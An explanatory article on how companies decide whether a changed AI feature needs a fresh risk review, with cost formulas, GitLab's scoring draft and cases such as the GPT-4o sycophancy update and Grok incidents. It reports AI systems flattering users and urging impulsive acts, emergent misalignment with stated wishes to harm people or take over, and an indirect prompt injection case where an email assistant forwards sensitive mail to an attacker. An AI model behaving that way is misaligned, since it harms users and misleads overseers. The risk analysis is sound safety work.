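# How organizations decide whether an AI feature is novel enough to need fresh risk review

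## What makes a changed AI feature count as new?

A risk review is a structured check of what harm a product feature could do and whether its safeguards are enough. Large technology companies carry one out before launch. *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (Protti, 2026) describes the process at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Reviewers there look for privacy, safety and security problems in a planned product, choose safeguards, and check that the product complies with the law.

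After a review, a company that runs an AI assistant may replace the model behind it, reword its instructions or connect it to another data source. Each time, someone has to decide whether the old review still covers the product. A "feature" here means anything a product can newly do, or does differently, for its users, so a new model counts even if the screen stays the same. People judge later changes against a baseline, which is the version that reviewers last examined in full.

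### Screening, review and two kinds of error

A large company makes too many changes to review every one in full. Meta conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year, according to Protti, and far more changes than that reach its code. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that checks up to 25,000 code changes a day. In one year, the number of changes per developer rose by 51%, with AI agents responsible for more than 80% of the growth, while the share reviewed within 24 hours fell. Code review is narrower than risk review, since it mostly looks for bugs, but both face the same shortage of reviewers' time.

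Companies put a short step called screening before the review. A condition that sends a change on to review is called a trigger. *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025), from the Australian government's Digital Transformation Agency, describes an unusually plain version of this process. An officer rates a proposed use of AI in each of a list of risk categories, and the highest rating becomes the overall one. If every risk is low, the officer may recommend skipping the full assessment, but a second officer has to agree. If any risk is medium or higher, the officer must do the full assessment, narrow the proposal until every rating is low, or drop it. Officers who are unsure about a rating choose the higher one.

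Meta's process is quicker. NPR (2025) reported on an internal slide saying that product teams would in most cases fill in a questionnaire and receive an "instant decision" from an AI system. Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions and still used human expertise for "novel and complex issues", but NPR also saw internal documents in which the company considered automating reviews of AI safety and youth risk. Protti's 2026 account similarly describes AI doing a first pass in most cases while experts concentrate on the most novel and high-impact ones, so how much expert attention a feature gets depends heavily on whether it is judged novel.

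Screening can let through a change that carries a serious unexamined risk (a missed change), or it can make people spend days reviewing something harmless (a needless review). A stricter screen reduces missed changes but adds needless reviews, so a company has to decide which error it would rather make. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that engineers at Amazon's Prime Video built to flag risky code before live sports broadcasts. The engineers explicitly preferred a needless review to a missed risky change, and had the model flag any change that scored 0.2 or more, instead of using the usual cut-off of 0.5.

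Needless reviews are also noticed sooner than missed changes. A needless review annoys the product team the same week, but a missed change can sit in a product for months, and nobody counts it if it happens to cause no harm. A company that adjusts its screening in response to complaints will therefore tend to loosen it.

### Four meanings of "novel"

Calling a feature novel may mean that it is new to the world, new to the organization, different from the baseline, or a source of risk that nobody has examined. Safety regulators have used all four meanings. For European railways, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) covers both what is innovative in the sector and what is new to the organization making the change. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft designs, takes the second meaning further. Under EASA's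 *21.B.70 Certification specifications* and the accompanying guidance, a technology is novel for a manufacturer that uses it for the first time, even if competitors know it well. EASA may also treat something the company has done before as novel if the know-how has not passed from one team to the next.

The same aviation rules also contain a different test, under which a design feature is "novel or unusual" if the existing certification requirements do not sufficiently cover it. This is close to the fourth meaning, and an older American rule for nuclear plants was closer still. The US nuclear regulator, NRC (1999), explained that operators could generally make a change without prior approval unless it altered the plant's technical specifications or involved an "unreviewed safety question".

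Whether a feature is new to the world is a different question from whether it raises new risks for the organization using it. If an assistant lays out its summaries in a way no product has used before, there is almost nothing new to examine. But if a bank gives its staff an AI search tool that a thousand other firms already run, it must work out for the first time which employees may see which documents through it.

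The size of the difference from the baseline is also misleading. Adams and colleagues mention large but trivial clean-ups of unused code, which are safe but may be flagged as risky by simple automated checks. Google gave an example of the opposite case, a new risk in something that did not change.

An API key is a string of characters that identifies a program to an online service. For over a decade, Google told developers that keys for services such as Maps were not secrets and could sit in the public code of a web page. Then Google released Gemini, its AI model, and let the same keys access it. As Leon explains in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, once anyone at a company switched on Gemini in the cloud project that an old Maps key belonged to, a stranger could copy the key from the company's website, read files the company had uploaded to Gemini and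 run up its bill. Willison (2026) pointed out that a developer unaware of the shared keys could very easily create this weakness by accident. In an archive of web pages from November 2025, Leon's team found 2,863 live keys with the weakness. Some were Google's own, including one that had been on a public page since at least February 2023, before the Gemini service existed.

A reviewer who compared that page with its baseline would have found no difference. Google first said the behavior was intended, but reclassified it as a bug a week later, after Leon's team showed examples from Google's own sites.

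Only the fourth meaning is in itself a reason for a risk review. A feature that is new to the world, new to the firm or different from the baseline deserves attention because it is more likely to carry a risk that nobody has looked at. Whoever writes a screening rule has to guess how much more likely.

### The ways an AI product changes

Some important changes to an AI product require little change to its code. The table lists the main kinds and the sort of question each can leave unanswered.

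| Change | What the company does | What the earlier review may not cover |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Replaces the underlying model with a newer or cheaper one | Skills and weaknesses the old model lacked |
| Post-training | Trains the model further, after its main training, to shape its behavior and skills | Behavior that shifted by accident |
| System prompt edit | Rewords the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's words | Requests the assistant used to decline |
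| Tool access | Connects the model to software it can operate, such as a calendar | Mistaken or manipulated actions |
| Memory | Lets the assistant keep information between conversations | Private or malicious content that resurfaces later |
| New data | Opens a further source to the assistant, such as customer records | Leaks of sensitive information |
| New users | Offers the product to another group, such as schoolchildren | Harms to which the first users were not prone |
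| More autonomy | Lets the assistant act without asking for confirmation | Errors that a person used to catch |
| Removed safeguard | Takes out a filter, a limit or a human check | Whatever the safeguard held back |

Public guidance covers parts of this list. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre warns that assistants that use tools, access data sources, keep memory and take actions may be tricked into exposing information or doing things their users never intended. The Digital Transformation Agency tells Australian officials to revise their earlier answers when data sources, functionality or user groups change.

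Some changes come from outside the organization, as when a supplier updates the model that a firm has built on. The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment* requires government bodies to recheck an assessment after a material change in scope, usage or operation. It also advises them to watch for changes they did not initiate, if necessary by requiring the vendor, by contract, to report updates. Without such an arrangement, a supplier's update may never be screened, because nobody inside the organization proposed it.

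### When a review is worth its cost

A simple rule of expected cost shows what a screener would need to know. Let *p* be the chance that a change brings a serious harm nobody has examined, *L* the loss if it does, *d* the chance that a review would prevent that loss, and *C* the cost of the review, including the delay. If the company skips the review, it expects to lose *p* × *L*. If it holds the review, it pays *C* for certain and still expects to lose *p* × *L* × (1 − *d*), because reviewers overlook things. The review is the cheaper course when

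*p* × *L* × *d* > *C*

If a change has *p* = 1%, *L* = $5 million, *d* = 0.4 and *C* = $8,000, the left side is 0.01 × $5,000,000 × 0.4 = $20,000. That is two and a half times the cost, so the company should review the change.

With the same *L*, *d* and *C*, the review pays for itself whenever *p* is above 8,000 ÷ (5,000,000 × 0.4), which is 0.4%, or one chance in 250. A company that put *p* at 0.3% would expect the $8,000 review to save only $6,000, so on its own figures it would be right to skip the review. The decision depends on whether the true chance is nearer 1% or 0.3%, and no one can tell which from a description of the feature.

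The other three quantities are also harder to estimate than they look. A company that counts only its own fines and lost customers will set *L* too low when the harm falls on other people. A single figure for *L* also hides the difference between a minor harm that is likely and a catastrophe that is not. And *d* depends on who does the review and how much time they get. If the reviewer is hurried and doesn't know the system, *d* may be close to zero, and the company then spends *C* for almost no benefit.

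### Estimating a risk before anyone has looked

Still, the main difficulty is estimating *p*, the probability that a change carries a serious unexamined harm. A review is supposed to find out whether the harm exists, but screening has to make that estimate beforehand, quickly and from signs that are easy to check.

Aviation regulators have the same problem. EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, cannot check every part of every new design, so it estimates the "likelihood of an unidentified non-compliance", meaning the chance that part of a design breaks a requirement without anyone noticing. Nobody has measured this likelihood directly, so EASA uses novelty, complexity and the manufacturer's record as proxies. For a manufacturer with a strong record, the likelihood is very low if the design is neither novel nor complex, low if it is one of these, and medium if it is both. For a manufacturer with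 a poor or unknown record, it is medium if neither is present and high if either or both are present. EASA then combines the likelihood with how critical the part is, much as the rule above multiplies *p* by *L*. The method determines how closely EASA checks a certification project, and the agency warns against using it to classify changes.

The best figures on how well easily checked signs predict risk come from software outages. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) tested a statistical model at Meta that scored code changes using factors such as the number of files modified and the author's experience with them. Holding back the riskiest 5% of changes would have caught 18.7% of severe incidents, the riskiest 10% would have caught 27.9%, and the riskiest half 84.6%. That is far better than chance, but even holding back half of all changes would have missed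 about 15% of the incidents. Adams and colleagues, describing a later version of the score, give the example of flagging 10% of changes to catch 60% of those that cause incidents.

The small size of a code change is weak evidence that it is safe, at least when the risk is an outage. Kurup and colleagues trained their Prime Video model on different groups of measures and compared the results by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of risky changes caught with the share of alarms that were justified. The model scored 0.565 when it used only the extent of the change, such as lines added and deleted, and 0.809 when it used only the structure and complexity of the code. Removing the measures of extent from the full model did not lower its score.

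Results will probably be worse for harms from AI features. When a service goes down, engineers notice and trace the cause, so Kurup and colleagues could check the model's scores against 377 incident reports that Amazon's engineers had attributed to changes. But an assistant that leaks a document or gives dangerous advice may not set off an alarm. A company that never learns of its missed changes cannot test its estimates of *p*, and may keep using an unreliable sign for years.

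### The email example

A hypothetical case makes the ways of screening easier to compare. A company offers an assistant that summarizes documents users upload, such as contracts and reports. Reviewers examined this version in full, so it is the baseline. The product team now wants the assistant to send email from the user's own account. The model and the customers stay the same. Engineers add one tool and a few lines to the system prompt.

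A product manager could accurately call this a standard email connection, while a security engineer could point out that it lets a system that reads text from strangers send email to strangers too.

*LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, published by the security organization OWASP, describes a similar scenario. A personal assistant summarizes incoming mail through an extension that can also send messages. An attacker emails the user a message with hidden instructions, a technique known as indirect prompt injection, and the model follows them, searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it to the attacker. One of OWASP's remedies is to use an extension that can only read mail. The makers of the document assistant cannot use that remedy because they want to add the ability to send messages.

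## Can a small change to an AI product cause a large change in risk?

A screener who judges a change by the size of the edit would let the document assistant's email tool through without a fresh risk review. This approach is already hard to defend for software outages, since Amazon's engineers learned little from the number of lines changed. An AI update can also change how the model treats users, in ways the company neither wanted nor tested for, even when the code runs perfectly.

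### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the spring of 2025, ChatGPT's default model was GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updated it. Engineers often test many small post-training changes separately, then combine them into one model and evaluate that model before launch. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own.

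One addition was a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to sample prompts, reward signals score them, and training makes the kinds of answers that score highly more likely. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement). The user ratings probably made the shift toward sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

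Before launch, offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked fine, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead with the launch. The company had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, so it had no measurement to weigh against the favorable results.

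OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected it to be fairly subtle. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. By Sunday the company could see that the model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fueling anger and urging impulsive actions. Late that night engineers changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI included "There's no such thing as a 'small' launch" among the lessons it drew.

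Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, give a somewhat different account, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss it. They also found that the version OpenAI restored, from late March, was itself too flattering, as chief executive Sam Altman acknowledged. Comparing the April model only with the March one would therefore have understated how much more flattering ChatGPT had become.

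OpenAI ran its checks on this update, but none of them measured sycophancy, the harm that occurred. In the cost rule, *d*, the chance that a review prevents the loss, was therefore low for sycophancy, however carefully the staff worked. As for the size of a change, the case shows that adjustments can each pass when tested separately and still fail when combined.

### Grok's prompt and the code around it

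Grok, xAI's chatbot, answers people publicly on the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. on May 14, 2025, someone changed its prompt there without authorization, according to the company statement in Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in reply to unrelated questions. *Manipulation of the system prompt*, from heise online, reports that this lasted a few hours and that xAI did not say how an unauthorized person could have had such extensive access.

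xAI said that the edit, which told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, had bypassed its review process. According to IT-Online, xAI would respond by publishing Grok's prompts, adding checks so that employees could not change them without review, and having a team monitor the answers around the clock. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change for an earlier episode in February.

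The July incident had a different cause. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's explanation that a July 7 update to code upstream of the bot brought back outdated instructions, which altered how Grok interpreted users' posts. Grok then praised Adolf Hitler and repeated antisemitic tropes. According to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*, xAI said the update led the bot to draw on existing posts even when they contained extremist views. The update was live for 16 hours. Wccftech reports that xAI said the cause was independent of the underlying language model. The company removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

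The May edit was meant to change what Grok said, so it shows only that a prompt edit can do that. The July incident is better evidence about accidents. It also shows a gap in the May remedies, which protected the prompt. A review triggered only by prompt edits can miss instructions that arrive through a code update.

Even weeks of testing may not catch a harmful line in a system prompt. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its coding assistant in March and April 2026. One was an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic tested it for several weeks, saw no decline and released it. When users complained, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. The change reduced code quality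 but endangered nobody. Anthropic now runs a broad suite of evaluations on every change to the product's system prompt.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Companies often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples of one task. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that this can change the model's behavior on unrelated tasks. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on thousands of coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then sometimes expressed a willingness to harm people and a wish to take over the world when asked about other subjects, while a version trained on secure code did not. They named this effect emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate was 20% on eight questions that Betley's team picked out afterward, but 6% on the 48 they had fixed in advance.

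Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect when they trained models on bad advice in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on incorrect car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery. Correct advice in the same fields had no such effect. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, which makes the problem harder to catch by skimming the training data. The effect was easy to reverse, though. Training on 200 harmless examples suppressed the misalignment that insecure code had caused.

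Later experiments disagree about how common the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, twice each with different random seeds, and only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned both times. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping the training early avoided misalignment and kept at least 90% of the skill the model was supposed to learn. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) used medical, financial and sports data instead, and found that 27% to 35% of responses to 168 unrelated prompts were misaligned. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect is brittle and may partly reflect surface features of the training data.

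In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment and tested them on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behavior. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained controls on the same prompts with good answers. The controls' behavior hardly changed, which is the most useful result for a company deciding whether to review an ordinary fine-tune. A firm with sound data therefore has little reason to expect emergent misalignment, but a screener who sees "narrow fine-tune" on a change form can't tell from that whether the data are sound. Fine-tuning on sound data can also have other side effects. Earlier research found that even benign fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests.

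A later change of settings can also expose a shift that testing missed. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned two small models on medical advice, varying the share that was harmful. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason step by step before answering. With reasoning on, its answers were indistinguishable from those of a model trained on correct advice until the harmful share exceeded three quarters, but with reasoning off, they grew steadily worse as the share rose. Kaplan induced the drift deliberately, so the experiment cannot show how often it occurs in products. But companies do adjust this setting for speed and cost. Another of Anthropic's three changes lowered the default reasoning effort in its coding assistant.

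### New versions, edited prompts and better tools

Updates can make a model's behavior much better or much worse. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) simulated long conversations with users who showed signs of delusion or believed conspiracy theories. They tested GPT-5 through OpenAI's API in October 2025 and compared the results with an August benchmark that used the same model name and the same 14 opening prompts. In August, harmful behaviors such as reinforcing a delusion were about ten times as frequent as helpful ones such as pushing back. By October the ratio had roughly reversed, while GPT-4o had barely changed. Fourteen conversations is a small sample, but the difference is very large, and a firm whose product used that model name would have received the new behavior without changing anything itself.

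That shift was an improvement, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro also improved between snapshots released a few months apart. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) measured how often models tried to persuade users of harmful things, and found that Gemini's rate of attempts fell by about 50 percentage points on topics such as committing physical violence. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that newer GPT and Claude versions refused substantially less by default than older ones, while a newer Qwen model refused more.

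An update that raises average quality still breaks some things that used to work. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) had models judge whether documents were relevant to a search. With one of the prompts tested, moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the judgments that Llama 3 had got right. Moving back lost 21.8% of the judgments that Llama 3.1 had got right, so returning to an older model also deserves screening. Predicting which answers will break is hard. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested several candidate signals and found none that worked universally.

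The effect of a prompt edit can be anywhere from negligible to very large. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) changed only the blank space in part of a prompt, in ten ways. Scores on 240 questions changed by −0.4 to +1.7 points for one small model and by −1.7 to +4.2 for another. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tested nine models with two short system prompts, one of which asked the model to support the user's autonomy. Scores differed most on leaving important decisions to the user, by 30 points on average and by 51 for one model, and least on correcting misinformation. The wording of those prompts was meant to change behavior, so the result is better evidence of how much a sentence can do than of what a typical edit does.

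A company can also keep the same model and purpose but improve the harness, the software that supplies the model's prompts and tools and manages the conversation history. This can increase risk if an earlier review accepted a possible misuse because the system was not capable of it. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of a set of programming tasks in one harness and 34% in another. For two other models, the gaps were 34 and nearly 48 percentage points.

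Gaps of that size seem to depend on a poor starting point. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) had AI models improve harnesses of varying quality and measured the gain on a normalized scale. On a test of general assistants, the average gain was 0.31 from a bare stub that scored zero, and only 0.02 from a harness that already worked well. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compared three well-developed commercial and open harnesses on seven models. It also reran the same setup with nothing changed, a control that most earlier studies lacked. On the hardest tasks, swapping the harness changed a median of 13% of outcomes, and so did rerunning the same setup. Among the exceptions, one harness trailed the others by 8 to 9 points with one model but led by 14 with another.

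Changing the harness can also affect compliance, not just skill, more in one model than in another. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested how well AI systems followed banking conduct rules in five harnesses, with 156 cases for each combination of system and harness. One model handled 93.6% of cases correctly when the harness included a reviewer, and 82.1% when it had to find the policy by searching. For another model, the harness made no detectable difference. Testing a harness change on one model is therefore a poor guide to its effect on another.

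### When a system that reads can also act

None of these experiments covers the change in the email example, which combines reading documents with sending email. A language model receives the company's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a document as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish the parts it should follow from the rest. When the assistant only writes summaries, a misleading document leads to a misleading summary, which the user reads before acting. Once the assistant can send email, text from a stranger can influence what goes out under the user's name, and nobody can take back a message after the recipient has read it.

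In the cost rule, adding the email tool raises both the chance of harm, *p*, and the loss, *L*. The chance rises because anyone who can put text in front of the assistant could cause harm. The loss rises because the damage can now include leaked documents and harm to other people. The same tool would add far less risk if the assistant read only the user's own notes.

The order of the changes does not affect the result. An assistant that can already send email and then gains access to web pages ends up with the same combination of abilities, although web access looks like just another data source. A screener who rates each addition separately can approve both. Grok could already read strangers' posts and publish replies in July 2025, when the faulty update changed how it treated what it read. Soon afterward, xAI described a related problem, quoted by Willison (2025). When users asked Grok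 4 for its surname, it searched the web and picked up a viral meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler".

### Systems that keep learning after release

In the cases so far, each company had at least one change that somebody could have screened. A system that kept learning from its users would have no single change to screen, because its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, would shift with use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains that today's models are frozen before evaluation, so test results stay valid until the next update. Memory features do not alter this, because they look up stored text and leave the weights unchanged.

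A January 2026 article describes a hypothetical coding assistant that sometimes refuses requests. Users who object usually have a legitimate purpose, so the assistant learns to refuse less, and after six months the original safety evaluation no longer describes it. One proposed answer is a drift bound, which would trigger a new evaluation once a model has moved a set distance from its evaluated state. According to the article, leading models did not yet use continual learning at scale.

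A drift bound requires a way to measure distance, and the number of edited lines is no help when nobody edits anything. *RADE* (2026) proposes a measure for ordinary updates that would also serve here, namely the share of requests for which the outcome changes:

*D* = Pr[ *g*<sub>old</sub>(*x*) ≠ *g*<sub>new</sub>(*x*) ]

Here *x* is a request, and *g* is the type of outcome a version produces, such as answering, declining or taking an action. If a firm replays 2,000 stored requests and 30 of them get a different type of outcome, *D* is 1.5%, and someone should look at those 30. The firm should also run the old version twice on the same requests. If 26 of them get a different type of outcome between those two runs, most of the apparent change between versions is noise.

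*RADE* warns that the measure misses changes in what an answer contains. The GPT-4o update shows that this gap can be serious, because a model that answers the same questions as before but flatters users more would score close to zero.

### How often updates change nothing that matters

The incidents at OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic prove that small changes can have large effects, but not how often this happens. They came to light because something went wrong, and companies seldom publicly explain updates that cause no trouble. To estimate the frequency, one would need to know how many comparable changes the companies made and how many of the apparently harmless ones did damage that nobody noticed.

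Studies that follow a series of changes come closer to answering this question, and their results are more reassuring. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, ran 35 successive releases of one coding harness on the same 50 tasks with the same model. They found no significant improvement in the share of tasks solved, though later releases used nearly twice as much computation. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) analyzed 642 programming tasks and attributed 32% of the variation in success to the task, 2.7% to the model and 0.3% to the harness.

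Ordinary prompt edits also often have little effect. In *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025), participants rewrote a model's instructions, and the researchers checked whether its answers to 20 held-out questions changed. With the standard method, about three answers changed on average, and four participants' revisions changed none. Safety behavior can also stay steady between model versions. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that the rate of unsafe output on one test of toxic content stayed below 0.12% from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1.

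These results make it likely that most small changes have no serious effect, but nearly all the results measure success at a task. An assistant could solve as many programming problems as before but leak more data. Averages over a test set also hide the rare failures that a risk review looks for. Companies' automated checks may also be weaker than the researchers' tests. Ben Sghaier and colleagues traced several declines in quality to particular code changes, each of which had passed all the project's automated checks.

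The samples are also too small for this decision. Suppose a firm examined 35 changes thoroughly and found no serious harm in any of them. If the changes were independent and equally risky, the true rate could still be about 8%, because at that rate 35 changes in a row would be harmless about one time in 20. In the worked example of the cost rule, a review was worth doing whenever *p* was above 0.4%. To show with the same confidence that *p* was lower than that, the firm would need about 750 harmless changes in a row. It would also have to examine each one closely enough to be sure it was harmless, which is the work that screening is meant to avoid.

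## How do software firms choose which features get a security review?

Firms often use questionnaires and lists of conditions that trigger a review to decide which features get a security review, in which experts look for ways an attacker could abuse the feature. These methods are useful when a firm cannot measure the risk of each change, because they take less work. GitLab, a company that makes software for storing and developing code, includes a draft scoring system in its public staff handbook that is detailed enough for outsiders to try on their own features.

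### GitLab's draft scoring system

Under GitLab's *Security Review Framework*, a product team requests a review by labeling the feature's planning page, ideally at the design stage. Software then posts twelve yes-or-no questions. Five concern the application: whether the feature handles customers' code, credentials or personal data, whether it uses third-party services, whether it adds a service component, and whether it affects login, permissions or encryption, directly or indirectly. The other seven concern infrastructure, such as new databases and changes to the network. If the team answers yes to any question, it gets a scored questionnaire from the security engineers who cover that area. A team that answers no to all twelve gets guidelines and checks its own work.

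None of the questions mentions AI, which makes some changes hard to classify. Suppose a team rewrites the system prompt of an assistant that reads customers' files. The team must answer yes to the question about personal data if it is describing the whole assistant, but it can truthfully answer no to every question if it is describing only the edit.

In the application questionnaire, the team scores the sensitivity of the data (1 to 4), how widely people can reach the feature (1 to 5), the effect on the system's architecture (1 to 4), the implementation (2 or 3) and the size of the launch (0 to 3). Software adds up the points. A total of 15 or more means critical risk, 12 to 14 means high risk, 8 to 11 means medium risk, and below 8 means low risk.

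For a critical feature, security engineers draw up a threat model, which is a structured account of who might attack the system and how. They also check the design and code, then attack the running feature to find vulnerabilities. GitLab's initial estimate is 10 days for each of these three stages. A high-risk feature gets a similar review in half the time, with a threat model that covers only the change. A feature that scores 11 or lower is rated medium or low, and no one outside the product team reviews it. The team works through the security standards itself and runs automated scanners.

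GitLab has not put this framework into use. The company labels it a draft, says it is in a dry run, and has yet to write the procedure for exceptions. Some parts are also inconsistent. A flowchart sends medium-risk features to self-service, while a later table puts them in the review queue. A sixth dimension, worth up to 5 points for past security problems, is listed but left out of the sum.

Novelty adds little to the total score. A new feature scores 3 for implementation and an enhancement to an existing feature scores 2, a difference of one point. Publicity can add up to three points, because the launch score depends on the announcements and events that accompany the release. A heavily publicized launch may attract more users and attackers, which is a reason to count publicity. But publicity doesn't change the flaws in the code, and a marketing decision can lower a feature's score from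 12 to 11.

Adding the scores also lets a low one offset a high one. For example, a new internal tool with direct access to customers' credentials might score 4 for data, 1 for exposure, 2 for architecture, 3 for implementation and 0 for launch. That totals 10, so the team does its own review. GitLab brings in data security specialists when the data score is 4, but only for reviews of high-risk and critical features. The Australian government's screening tool avoids this problem by using the highest rating as the overall rating.

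### Two scores for the email tool

The document assistant that will soon be able to send email would easily pass GitLab's yes-or-no stage, since it handles personal data and connects to an outside mail service. People could reasonably answer the scored questionnaire differently, as the two columns below show.

| Dimension | Higher answer | Lower answer |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 4: direct access to personal data | 3: processes untrusted data |
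| Exposure | 4: open to all signed-in users | 4: open to all signed-in users |
| Architecture | 3: connects to a service outside the trust boundary | 2: adds a function inside the trust boundary |
| Implementation | 3: new feature | 2: enhancement |
| Launch | 1: third of four launch tiers | 0: lowest launch tier |
| Total | 15, critical | 11, medium |

A trust boundary separates the parts of a system that its makers trust from those they don't. Someone who gives the lower answers could argue that the assistant already had the documents, that the company already runs a mail connection for other products, and that users will see one more button in an assistant they know. The tool gets GitLab's fullest review if the answers are higher, while the product team fills in a checklist if they are lower.

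The system is more robust than those two totals suggest. Four answers are in dispute, each with two possible scores, which gives 16 combinations. One combination totals 11, one totals 15, and the other 14 total between 12 and 14, so a team that chose even one of the higher answers would get a review.

In practice, though, the four answers are not independent. A team that thinks of the tool as a standard email connection will tend to pick the lower answer every time, because all four follow from that description. A second reader who disagreed with any one answer would trigger a review, but GitLab's published steps don't include a second reader before the software adds up the points. Adding the missing score for past security problems would also help, since a single point would raise the total to 12.

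The email tool is dangerous mainly because the assistant has direct access to personal data, processes untrusted data, and can now also send messages. Even the higher column leaves out this combination, because the first two are alternative answers on the same scale and the team picks one.

In a personal essay on Microsoft's website, a security reviewer who has worked on more than 200 of the company's products explains why reviewers can't check every combination of components. Checking each of *N* components against a list of *m* questions takes *m* × *N* checks, which is manageable. But flaws also arise between components, for instance when one passes on unchecked data and another treats it as already checked. There are *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs to examine, so a product with 100 components has 4,950 pairs, and it has over 160,000 groups of three. The total for groups of every size is about 2<sup>*N*</sup>,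 far more than anyone could check.

Most of those combinations never occur in a real product, according to the essay, so the figures don't justify trying to review everything. But they do show why a form about a single feature can miss so much. When a team adds one component to a product that has 100, it creates 100 new pairs, but the form describes only the new component.

### Reviews that do not block a release

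GitLab's current *Application Security Review Process* lists 16 conditions instead of using points. Any one of them is a reason to contact the security team. They include changes to an existing security control, new database queries and "dealing with user supplied data". The email tool meets that last condition however its makers describe it, as does almost everything else an AI assistant does.

GitLab can use such broad triggers because developers keep working during a review and may release the feature before the reviewers have finished. The handbook calls the reviews "guardrails instead of a gate" and says many lower-priority features will probably never get a full one. Each request goes into a queue with a priority from 1 to 4, based mainly on the sensitivity of the data and the feature's record of vulnerabilities. Engineers who are unsure assign the higher priority.

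A feature's priority in the queue then determines whether it gets reviewed. According to GitLab's *AppSec Review Template Process*, the team has prioritized only the top level since November 2023 because it lacks capacity. That level covers the most sensitive class of data, login and permissions, encryption, and features with a history of serious or repeated flaws. An email tool that handled the second most sensitive class of data would be priority 2 and might wait indefinitely, even though it met the trigger for review.

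Under the draft framework, security engineers may never hear about a feature that gets a low score. Under the current process, they probably hear about it but may not have time to review it before its release. A missed review then at least leaves a record, and GitLab says it wants to use the queue to track how many vulnerabilities outsiders later report in the listed features. Doing so could show a firm whether its priorities were right.

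Reviewers using the template also finish by naming a reasonable time for the next review, such as shortly before launch or when the component changes substantially. Because they have just studied the system, they are better placed to say which changes would matter than a product manager filling in a form a year later.

### What other organizations treat as a trigger

OWASP SAMM, a scheme for organizations to grade their own security practices, describes three levels of threat modeling. At the first level, a team that extends an existing application looks only at the newly added functions. For the email tool, this might produce sensible checks on recipients and sending limits but miss the documents that could contain an attacker's instructions. At the second level, the organization defines in advance which changes reopen an old threat model, such as a change of technology or a move to a new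 environment. At the third, it also regularly reviews existing models for new threats, perhaps once a year. Only this regular review would have had much chance of catching Google's exposed API keys, because nothing on the affected web pages had changed.

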